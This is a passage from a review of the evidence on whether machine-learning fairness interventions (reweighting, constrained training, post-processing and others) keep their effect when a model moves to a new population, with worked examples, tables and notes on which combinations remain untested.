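The ranking of interventions is unstable even without distribution shift. *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018) tested several methods on five datasets, each split at random into training and test data ten times. Fairness varied widely between splits, and no method was best overall. Part of this variation is probably sampling noise, since the smallest dataset had only 118 people. *FairPrep* (2019) points out that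 the earlier study tuned the interventions but left the baseline models at their default settings, and its own experiments with default settings showed similar variation.

In *Different Horses for Different Courses*, Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested how tuning affects seven methods that act during training. They used seven tabular datasets and varied the random seed, the strength of each intervention, the size of the network and its training settings. An earlier benchmark that used a single configuration had ranked HSIC first, but on UCI Adult two other methods matched or beat it under different settings. With large batches and a high learning rate, most of the methods that usually did best failed to train, while two kinds of adversarial training did well. When Ganesh and colleagues compared only the best versions of each method, several methods were competitive on almost every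 dataset.

Retraining also changed decisions about individuals. On Adult, 17% of people received predictions that varied among models of similar accuracy without a fairness intervention. With an intervention, the share was between 28% and 47%. Two models from the same family can therefore have similar fairness gaps on the source data but treat many people differently, so their gaps could diverge on the target data.

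Instability becomes a bigger problem when a developer trains many models and keeps the one with the smallest measured gap. Suppose every model has a true gap of 10 points, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The lowest of 10 measurements will be about 5.4 points on average, and the lowest of 1,000 will be close to zero. When the developer tests the chosen model on new people, its gap returns to about 10 points, so the intervention seems to have failed to transfer even though the population has not changed. The real effect is smaller because models tested on the same people share much of their error. It still puts families of interventions with many settings at a disadvantage, because their results on the source data are the most inflated.

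Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, call this discrimination hacking, or d-hacking, whether it is deliberate or accidental. The name is by analogy with p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses until one gives a significant result. Black, Gillis and Hall trained four kinds of model to reduce the demographic parity gap between men and women in mortgage data from Boston. Over ten random splits, logistic regression was the least fair, with an average gap of 20 points compared with 9 to 11 for the others. But on its best split its gap was 6.7 points, the smallest of the four. By reporting only that split, a company could make logistic regression look like the fairest model.

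They also tested models in new places. The table gives the demographic parity gap, in percentage points, for an income task in two states and a mortgage task in a central county of Boston and a more rural area nearby.

| Model | California (source) | Tennessee (target) | Central Boston (source) | Rural area (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 7.8 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 12.1 |
| Logistic regression | 3.5 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 30.6 |
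| Random forest | 8.8 | 12.7 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Support vector machine | 3.3 | 11.5 | 1.1 | 2.7 |

Every gap grew, and in both cases the fairest model on the source was not the fairest on the target. This change in ranking is weak evidence, because the two fairest models on each source were only 0.1 to 0.3 points apart. The amount by which each gap grew is more informative. All four models had the same aim and used the same fairness software, but in the mortgage data the gap grew by 22 points for logistic regression and by less than 2 for the support vector machine. The choice of underlying model may therefore affect transfer as much as the choice of intervention. There was no untreated model for comparison, so the interventions' effects on the target are unknown.

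The choice of datasets adds to the uncertainty. Simson and colleagues criticise earlier comparisons for relying on a narrow range of datasets, often chosen for convenience. Friedler, Gardner, Ganesh and their respective colleagues all used UCI Adult, so their results are less independent than they seem.

### Correcting the baseline first

An intervention can also look good because the untreated model was trained on data that didn't match the target. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) studies the case where only the proportions of two groups change. If one group is rare in the source data and common in the target data, an untreated model gives it too little weight. A fairness constraint may shift weight towards that group and so raise accuracy on the target. Reweighting the groups to match the target, without any fairness constraint, might raise accuracy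 more.

But full reweighting can let a few people dominate the training, as it can under covariate shift. Suppose the source has 1,000 people, 50 of them in the minority, and the target has equal groups. The 50 must then count as much as the other 950, so each has 19 times the weight of a majority member. Asiaee and Aryan therefore recommend a compromise. If λ is the minority's share of the total weight, their limit on the extra error on the target has the form

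a × (λ − target share)² + b × (λ − source share)² + a constant.

The first term is the harm from training for the wrong population. Its coefficient a is larger when the two groups need different models. The second term is the harm from relying on few people, and b is larger when the minority sample is small. The limit is lowest at

λ = (1 − γ) × target share + γ × source share, where γ = b/(a + b).

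With γ = 0.4, the minority's share of the weight in the example is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32, and each minority member has about 9 times the weight of a majority member. This is called shrinkage because it pulls the weights back towards the source proportions. A user tries several values of γ and keeps the one that gives the lowest error on held-out source data weighted to match the target.

They tested this on Adult, with 1,000 training records. Women made up 5% of the source and 50% of the target.

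| Model | Accuracy on the target |
|---|---|
| Untreated, uncorrected | 74.8% |
| Fairness penalty, uncorrected | 76.2% |
| Untreated, with shrinkage weights | 77.5% |

The fairness penalty seems to raise accuracy by 1.4 points over the usual baseline, but it lowers accuracy by 1.3 points relative to the corrected baseline. Comparison with a corrected baseline might also overturn the 1.8-point gain that Maity and colleagues found on COMPAS with a target of equal groups.

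The argument is sound, but the experiment is less convincing. Another test on Adult used the same number of records and had a worse mismatch, with women making up only 1% of the source. Yet the uncorrected model was right for 82.3% of people, and shrinkage added only 0.1 percentage points. Asiaee and Aryan do not explain why an uncorrected model did so much worse in the main demonstration.

Correcting the baseline can change the measured effect on fairness too. When women made up 10% of the source, the untreated model's demographic parity gap on the target was 9.8 points without the correction and 8.2 with it. A penalty that eliminated the gap would therefore have a measured effect of 9.8 or 8.2 points, depending on the baseline.

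Some interventions change the groups' weights as a side effect, which complicates comparisons between families of interventions. Resampling that draws each group equally often is the same as full reweighting for a target population with equal-sized groups. On such a target, it might beat constrained training merely because it corrected the proportions. Shrinkage weights would give every family the same starting point, but only if the user knows the target's group proportions and nothing else has changed.

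### Does post-processing need a large gap to begin with?

The size of the original gap may also affect whether an intervention helps. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* applies group thresholds to up to three kinds of model in each of its eight evaluations. The thresholds reduced the demographic parity gap in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and domain where it started above 20 points, and increased it in 3 of the 4 where it started below 5 points.

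These counts understate the pattern for large gaps, because measurement problems explain all five exceptions. Four came from very small groups. The criminal justice test set had seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and the study measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest selection rates, even if those groups were tiny. For logistic regression, thresholds seemed to increase the gap from 54.5 to 71.4 points, but among groups with at least 30 people, they reduced it from 38.5 to 18.7 points.

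The fifth exception was a random forest that predicted students' results. It fitted its training data perfectly, so thresholds chosen on those data did not suit new students, and the gap rose from 23.5 to 36.3 points. With thresholds chosen on held-out students, the gap fell to 0.7 points. But the 14 combinations are not independent, because two of the eight evaluations use the same law school data. Counting those data once leaves 6 successes out of 11 or 7 out of 12, before correcting for the measurement problems.

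The evidence that thresholds harm models that are nearly fair is much weaker. One of the three increases was from 1.8 to 1.9 points, which could easily be chance. The other two were in agricultural lending, where the thresholds also changed the number of positive predictions. The untreated models used a standard threshold, while the treated ones used thresholds that weighted accuracy among defaulters and among repayers equally. For gradient boosting, the share of businesses predicted to default rose from about 2% to between 16% and 19%. The gap rose from 0.9 to 3.1 points but shrank relative to those rates. An untreated model with a threshold chosen by the same accuracy criterion would have shown how much of the increase came from the fairness constraint.

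Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) reach a more pessimistic conclusion about post-processing in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*. They inferred causal graphs from real datasets, but the direction of some arrows remained uncertain. The Adult data, for example, fit both a graph where gender affects occupation and one where occupation affects gender. They generated new data from each graph and checked whether a practice had the same effect on fairness in both. Group thresholds and a second post-processing method failed this test in most cases. The researchers did not test reweighting or constrained training this way, so the result does not show that post-processing is more fragile than those methods.

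Both studies also refitted the thresholds for each dataset, so neither measured transfer. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* simulates drift after deployment by moving each model's fairness gap 60% of the way from its value with the intervention back to its value without it, so the amount of fairness lost was an assumption of the test.

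## Which methods, shifts, metrics and domains have hardly been tested?

Studies have most often tested census data with demographic parity or error rates. The tables below show how many research groups have tested each family of intervention from source to target. A study counts if it measured fairness or worst-group accuracy on the target and included a model without the intervention. "None" means that neither the two surveys of the field nor later work contains such a study, not that an intervention failed.

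In the first table, the last column covers natural shifts, and the others cover shifts that researchers built to isolate one kind of change.

| Family | Demographic | Covariate | Label | Conditional | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting and resampling | One | None | One | None | Several |
| Constrained training | One | Several | Several | None | Several |
| Adversarial training and aligned representations | Several | Several | Several | None | Several |
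| Post-processing | One | One | None | None | Several |
| Built for shift, including worst-group training | Several | Several | Several | None | Several |

In the second table, the four metrics cover any kind of shift, and the four domains cover natural shifts only.

| Family | Demographic parity | Error rates | Calibration | Worst group | Census | Health | Faces | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
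| Reweighting and resampling | One | Several | None | Several | One | Several | None | None |
| Constrained training | Several | Several | None | Several | Several | None | None | None |
| Adversarial training and aligned representations | Several | Several | None | Several | Several | Several | Several | None |
| Post-processing | Several | Several | None | One | Several | One | None | None |
| Built for shift, including worst-group training | Several | Several | None | Several | Several | Several | Several | None |

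The evidence behind some of the filled cells is weaker than it appears. For example, none of these studies tested reweighing alone on a new population. Ghodsi and colleagues combined it with a fairness penalty, and the hospital studies used resampling instead. Researchers could run this test on census data with existing software.

No study has tested constrained training across real hospitals. The closest is the kidney-injury experiment by Singh and colleagues, who altered the records of one set of patients. On the altered records, an ordinary model had a fairness violation of 0.040, and the same model with a fairness constraint had one of 0.019. Also using a causal graph to choose the inputs left the violation at 0.019, so the constraint accounts for the whole gain in fairness. The public chest X-ray datasets would allow a test across real hospitals.

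An empty cell means that a combination has not been tested, not that a test found no effect. LAFTR had no effect on FairFace, which is a real negative result, whereas the tests by Zong and colleagues across hospitals and scanners were too small to detect a benefit. Nobody has tested ordinary post-processing under an isolated label shift, although there is a clear theoretical prediction and Variant IV of the bank data from Jesus and colleagues would be suitable for the test.

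### How narrow are the tests of methods designed for shift?

*Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* lists 26 methods, some of which address more than one type of shift. Eighteen address covariate shift, five address label shift, five address demographic shift, and five address a change in the association between group and outcome. Only three address conditional shift, which explained most of the large accuracy losses between states in the WhyShift experiments. Twenty-two of the methods are designed for fairness between groups, two for treating similar individuals alike, and two for predictions that would stay the same if a person's sensitive attribute were different.

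| Tested on | Methods with enough information | Number that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, COMPAS or census data | 16 | 9 |
| A natural shift | 16 | 6 |
| More than one fairness metric | 7 | At least 3 |

The counts in the first two rows come from the survey's table of datasets for 11 of the 26 methods and from the original papers for five more. The other ten may have used the same datasets, so the counts are minimums for the full list. A shift counts as natural if the source and target data come from different places, years, hospitals or image collections. Of the six methods tested on natural shifts, two are not new interventions. They are the limits derived by Chen and colleagues and the diagnostic test by Schrouff and colleagues.

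Neither survey lists the metrics each study reported, so the third row uses only papers whose experiments are described in earlier sections or below. Barrainkua and colleagues do list the fairness criteria that five worst-case methods can handle (several for three of the methods, one for the other two), but not whether the methods have been tested on those criteria.

Researchers also seldom report how methods built for shift perform when the population stays the same. *Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift* tested this by splitting its data at random. Its weight-perturbation method was best on only one dataset, and the ordinary fairness penalty and adversarial training were strong competitors. A user who expects little change may therefore do better with an ordinary intervention. Existing benchmarks contain the data needed to test methods without shift.

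### Few clinical methods leave the hospital that built them

*Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* (Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies from 2018 to October 2024 that presented a way to reduce bias in medical AI. The search found 340 records, of which the review kept 16 studies. Four tested their method on an independent institution, population or dataset, and a fifth did so partially, using a competition's test set. None of the 16 evaluated a method prospectively, on new patients in a working clinic.

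Only one of the four external tests compared groups of patients, using images of skin lesions to compare them by skin colour. Of the other three, one dealt with differences in how hospitals stain tissue, one with differences between hospitals in COVID-19 screening, and one with groups of surgeons. In seven of the 16 studies, "bias" mainly meant something other than unfairness between groups of people, such as a shortage of faulty treatment plans in the training data.

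The review does not cover the whole field, because it excluded work on MIMIC, the Boston intensive-care records, if the main purpose was technical benchmarking, and its searches relied on terms such as "bias mitigation". But prospective tests would probably have been prominent enough to find. Archived records cannot make up for the lack of such tests, which require a hospital to use the model and record what happens to its patients.

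### Calibration after an intervention

In one of the 16 studies, Barda and colleagues adjusted two existing risk scores, for cardiovascular disease and bone fractures, until their predictions were close to the observed risk in many overlapping subgroups. Each dataset covered more than a million people. For the cardiovascular score, a ratio comparing observed with predicted risk improved from 1.25 to 1.04, where 1 is ideal. But the test patients came from the same population as those used for the adjustment, so the study did not test whether the adjustment would work in a different population.

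Theory gives a reason to expect this kind of adjustment to transfer under covariate shift. A score is multicalibrated if it is calibrated within every group in a large collection, including overlapping ones. Suppose half the applicants with a score of 0.6 are young and half are old, and 70% of the young and 50% of the old repay. Overall, 60% repay, which matches the score. But in a state where 80% of these applicants are old, only 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 50% = 54% repay. If the score had been calibrated within each age group, 60% would repay whatever the mix of ages.

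More generally, take people with the same score s. Their average error on the target is proportional to

average of ω(X) × (Y − s) on the source,

where ω is the ratio used earlier, which states how common people with features X are on the target relative to the source. If the collection of groups is rich enough to represent ω, multicalibration on the source makes this average zero. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) sets out the condition formally: multiplying any function that defines a group by ω must give another function in the collection. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) cites two studies in which multicalibrated models often predicted better than reweighting to match the target, both overall and for subgroups. That is encouraging, but it is evidence about prediction error and not about calibration gaps after an ordinary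 fairness intervention.

Label shift is more of a threat. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* points out that precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, does not change in proportion to the base rate. With a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, a fall in the base rate from 10% to 5% lowers the selection rate from 26% to 23% and precision from 31% to 17%. An audit of selection rates alone would miss most of this change. Researchers could test calibration on any source and target data with recorded outcomes, including the census data.

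### Intersecting groups

Evidence on intersecting groups, such as Black women, comes mostly from tests without distribution shift. Simson and colleagues include pairs of sensitive attributes for datasets that have fewer than four such attributes, but they split each dataset at random, so their tests involve no shift. Ghodsi and colleagues criticize an earlier study of intersecting groups in the new census data for also not testing under shift.

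The X-ray study by Yang and colleagues is an exception, but its results for sex and race together depend on a single destination, Stanford.

The national census data include enough people to test many combinations of two attributes, but data from a single state often do not, as in the earlier South Dakota example. Researchers could combine several years of data, but this might hide changes between years.

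### Attributes that are missing or different on the target

Barrainkua and colleagues sort methods by what the user knows about people on the target, besides their features. Their survey found the following:

| Known about people on the target | Same attribute as on the source | Different attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome and sensitive attribute | Methods exist | Methods exist |
| Sensitive attribute only | Methods exist | Methods exist |
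| Outcome only | None | None |
| Neither | Methods exist | None |

In all three empty cells, the sensitive attribute is missing on the target. The gap is smaller than it seems when the source and target share the same sensitive attribute, because a user who knows only the target outcomes could ignore them and use a method that needs neither outcomes nor the attribute on the target. One such method reweights the source data to match the target's features as closely as possible while keeping the groups balanced on the source. *Fair Classification under Covariate Shift and Missing Protected Attribute* (2022) addresses a harder case, where the attribute is missing from both the source and the target, by using features related to it.

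*Transfer of Machine Learning Fairness across Domains* (2019) tested a change of sensitive attribute, using data on race to help make a model fairer between men and women, and vice versa. Over 30 trials on Adult and on COMPAS, the method reduced the gap in false positive rates and needed fewer examples with the new attribute than earlier methods. But both attributes came from the same dataset, so the paper did not test the method on a new population.

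Nobody has isolated how fairness interventions perform when two datasets record the same attribute differently, as UTKFace and FairFace do with race. Researchers could simulate this by merging or splitting the racial categories in census data, or by hiding race from the method and using it only to evaluate the result. Where race is not recorded, researchers cannot test fairness across racial groups without new data.

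### Conditional shift and biased labels

Of the three surveyed methods that address conditional shift, two update the model as new outcomes arrive, so they don't test a fixed intervention. Variant V of the bank data has an artificial conditional shift that nobody seems to have used to test one. The census data contain natural conditional shifts, such as the one from California to Puerto Rico, where studies have judged interventions on accuracy but not on fairness gaps.

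Biased labels are a special case, in which the recorded outcome is wrong more often for one group. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative and separately removed members of that group from the training data. Changing the labels affected fairness much more than removing people did. Even changing 20% of the positive labels, which the study calls weak bias, could have a sizeable effect.

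The choice of metric then becomes critical. Suppose half of each group would repay, but a fifth of group 2's repayers have been recorded as defaulters. A perfect model approves 50 of 100 people in group 2. According to the records, 40 of them are repayers and 10 are defaulters, out of 40 recorded repayers and 60 recorded defaulters. The model therefore appears to have these rates:

| | True positive rate | False positive rate |
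|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Group 2 | 100% | 17% |

The perfect model satisfies equal opportunity but violates equalized odds. Blum and Stangl's proof in *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) shows a similarly sharp difference between the two constraints. It also shows that reweighting corrects only some of the kinds of bias it considers. *How to be fair?* (2024) extends this approach to combinations of two fairness criteria with two sources of bias, wrong labels and selective sampling. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) derives weights that make training on biased labels equivalent to training on the true labels, if its assumptions about the bias hold.

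These theories are useful, but testing them requires both the biased and the true labels. Akpinar and colleagues simulated both. Defrance and colleagues used real data, but for only 856 students. Further tests need new data, such as medical images that several specialists have relabelled.

### Rankings and amounts

Both surveys cover only classification, and no study found for this report tests a fairness intervention for regression (predicting an amount) under shift. The census records contain people's incomes, so researchers could use the same states and years to predict income in dollars instead of whether it exceeds $50,000.

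Rankings have received slightly more attention. *Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment* (2023) compared two post-processing methods on Adult and COMPAS, one that transforms a group's scores and one that reorders people directly. The metric is the gap between the chance that a positive from group 1 ranks above a negative from group 2 and the chance that a positive from group 2 ranks above a negative from group 1. With a linear model, scores had similar distributions in the training and test data, and both methods kept the gap small. With boosted models, the distributions differed, and only the reordering method kept the gap small.

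This suggests that a learned transformation of scores can be fragile, but the difference came from how the models fitted their training data, not from a new population. *Ensuring User-side Fairness in Dynamic Recommender Systems* (2023) concerns recommendations that change over time, where researchers could test rankings on later data.

### Data from outside the United States

Most tests on populations outside the United States are medical, such as those using X-rays from Alicante and Hanoi. Simson and colleagues could find only ten suitable datasets when they allowed one per country. *Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction* (2022) covers four study populations but reports the interventions separately for each, so it does not show whether an intervention transfers from one population to another.

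Better data exist, though not all are public. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) studied predictions of long-term unemployment using a 2% sample of German labour records from 1970 to 2021, with more than 60 million entries. A researcher with access could fit an intervention on data from before a recession and test it on data from afterwards, which the census studies have not done.

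*Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) used more than 500,000 applications to a large European bank, training models on six months of data and testing them on the next two months. *FairGBM* (2022), which adds fairness constraints to gradient boosting, describes similar data in which fraud rates gradually change. Both datasets are private, but the artificial data from Jesus and colleagues are public.

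Testing in more countries would also mean comparing different groups, and no existing dataset can determine which ones to compare. *Globalizing Fairness Attributes in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that researchers working on health in Africa need to decide which attributes and definitions of fairness matter locally. It also warns that developers there often adapt large models trained elsewhere because local data are scarce, and that an earlier fairness intervention may not survive the adaptation.

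### People who respond to the model

A model can change its own target population because people adjust to its decisions. *Unfairness Despite Awareness* (2021) proves that this can make a fair classifier less fair than an ordinary one. This can happen when the fair classifier closes a gap by becoming more selective.

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in each group with these credit scores:

| Credit score | Group 1 | Group 2 |
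|---|---|---|
| 620 or above | 25 | 25 |
| 600 to 619 | 25 | 5 |
| 580 to 599 | 5 | 15 |
| Below 580 | 45 | 55 |

With a threshold of 600, the lender approves 50 people in group 1 and 30 in group 2, a gap of 20 people. Raising the threshold to 620 closes the gap if scores stay the same. But if everyone who is no more than 20 points short raises their score enough to pass, the lender again approves 50 and 30 people at the higher threshold. If it had kept the threshold at 600, it would have approved 55 and 45, a gap of 10 people.

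Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, write that group fairness has been widely studied in settings where people change their features to influence a decision, but fairness between similar individuals has not. They prove that any fixed threshold violates individual fairness in this setting, and propose randomised decisions instead. Fairness has been studied less in performative prediction, the wider study of models whose use changes the data they later receive. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (2024) counts only a few papers on the subject. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, cites two papers that both conclude that a model trained to be fair can become unfair once its use changes the population.

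According to *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), most work assumes that people respond to a model by changing how they appear in the data. A borrower who closes an unused account to raise a credit score may be no likelier to repay, which breaks the link between features and outcome, whereas paying off debts may make repayment likelier and can preserve that link. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) argues that earlier work on long-term fairness also neglects how a policy can change the way people's circumstances develop.

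Theory and simulation can show that such failures are possible, but measuring how often they happen requires records from before and after an organisation starts using a model, preferably with comparison records from a similar population where the model is not used. The German labour records cover many years, but *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (2021) reports that the country's employment service relied mainly on case workers and made very little use of statistical profiling. Researchers can therefore use those records to study how a population changes over decades, but not how job seekers respond to a model.
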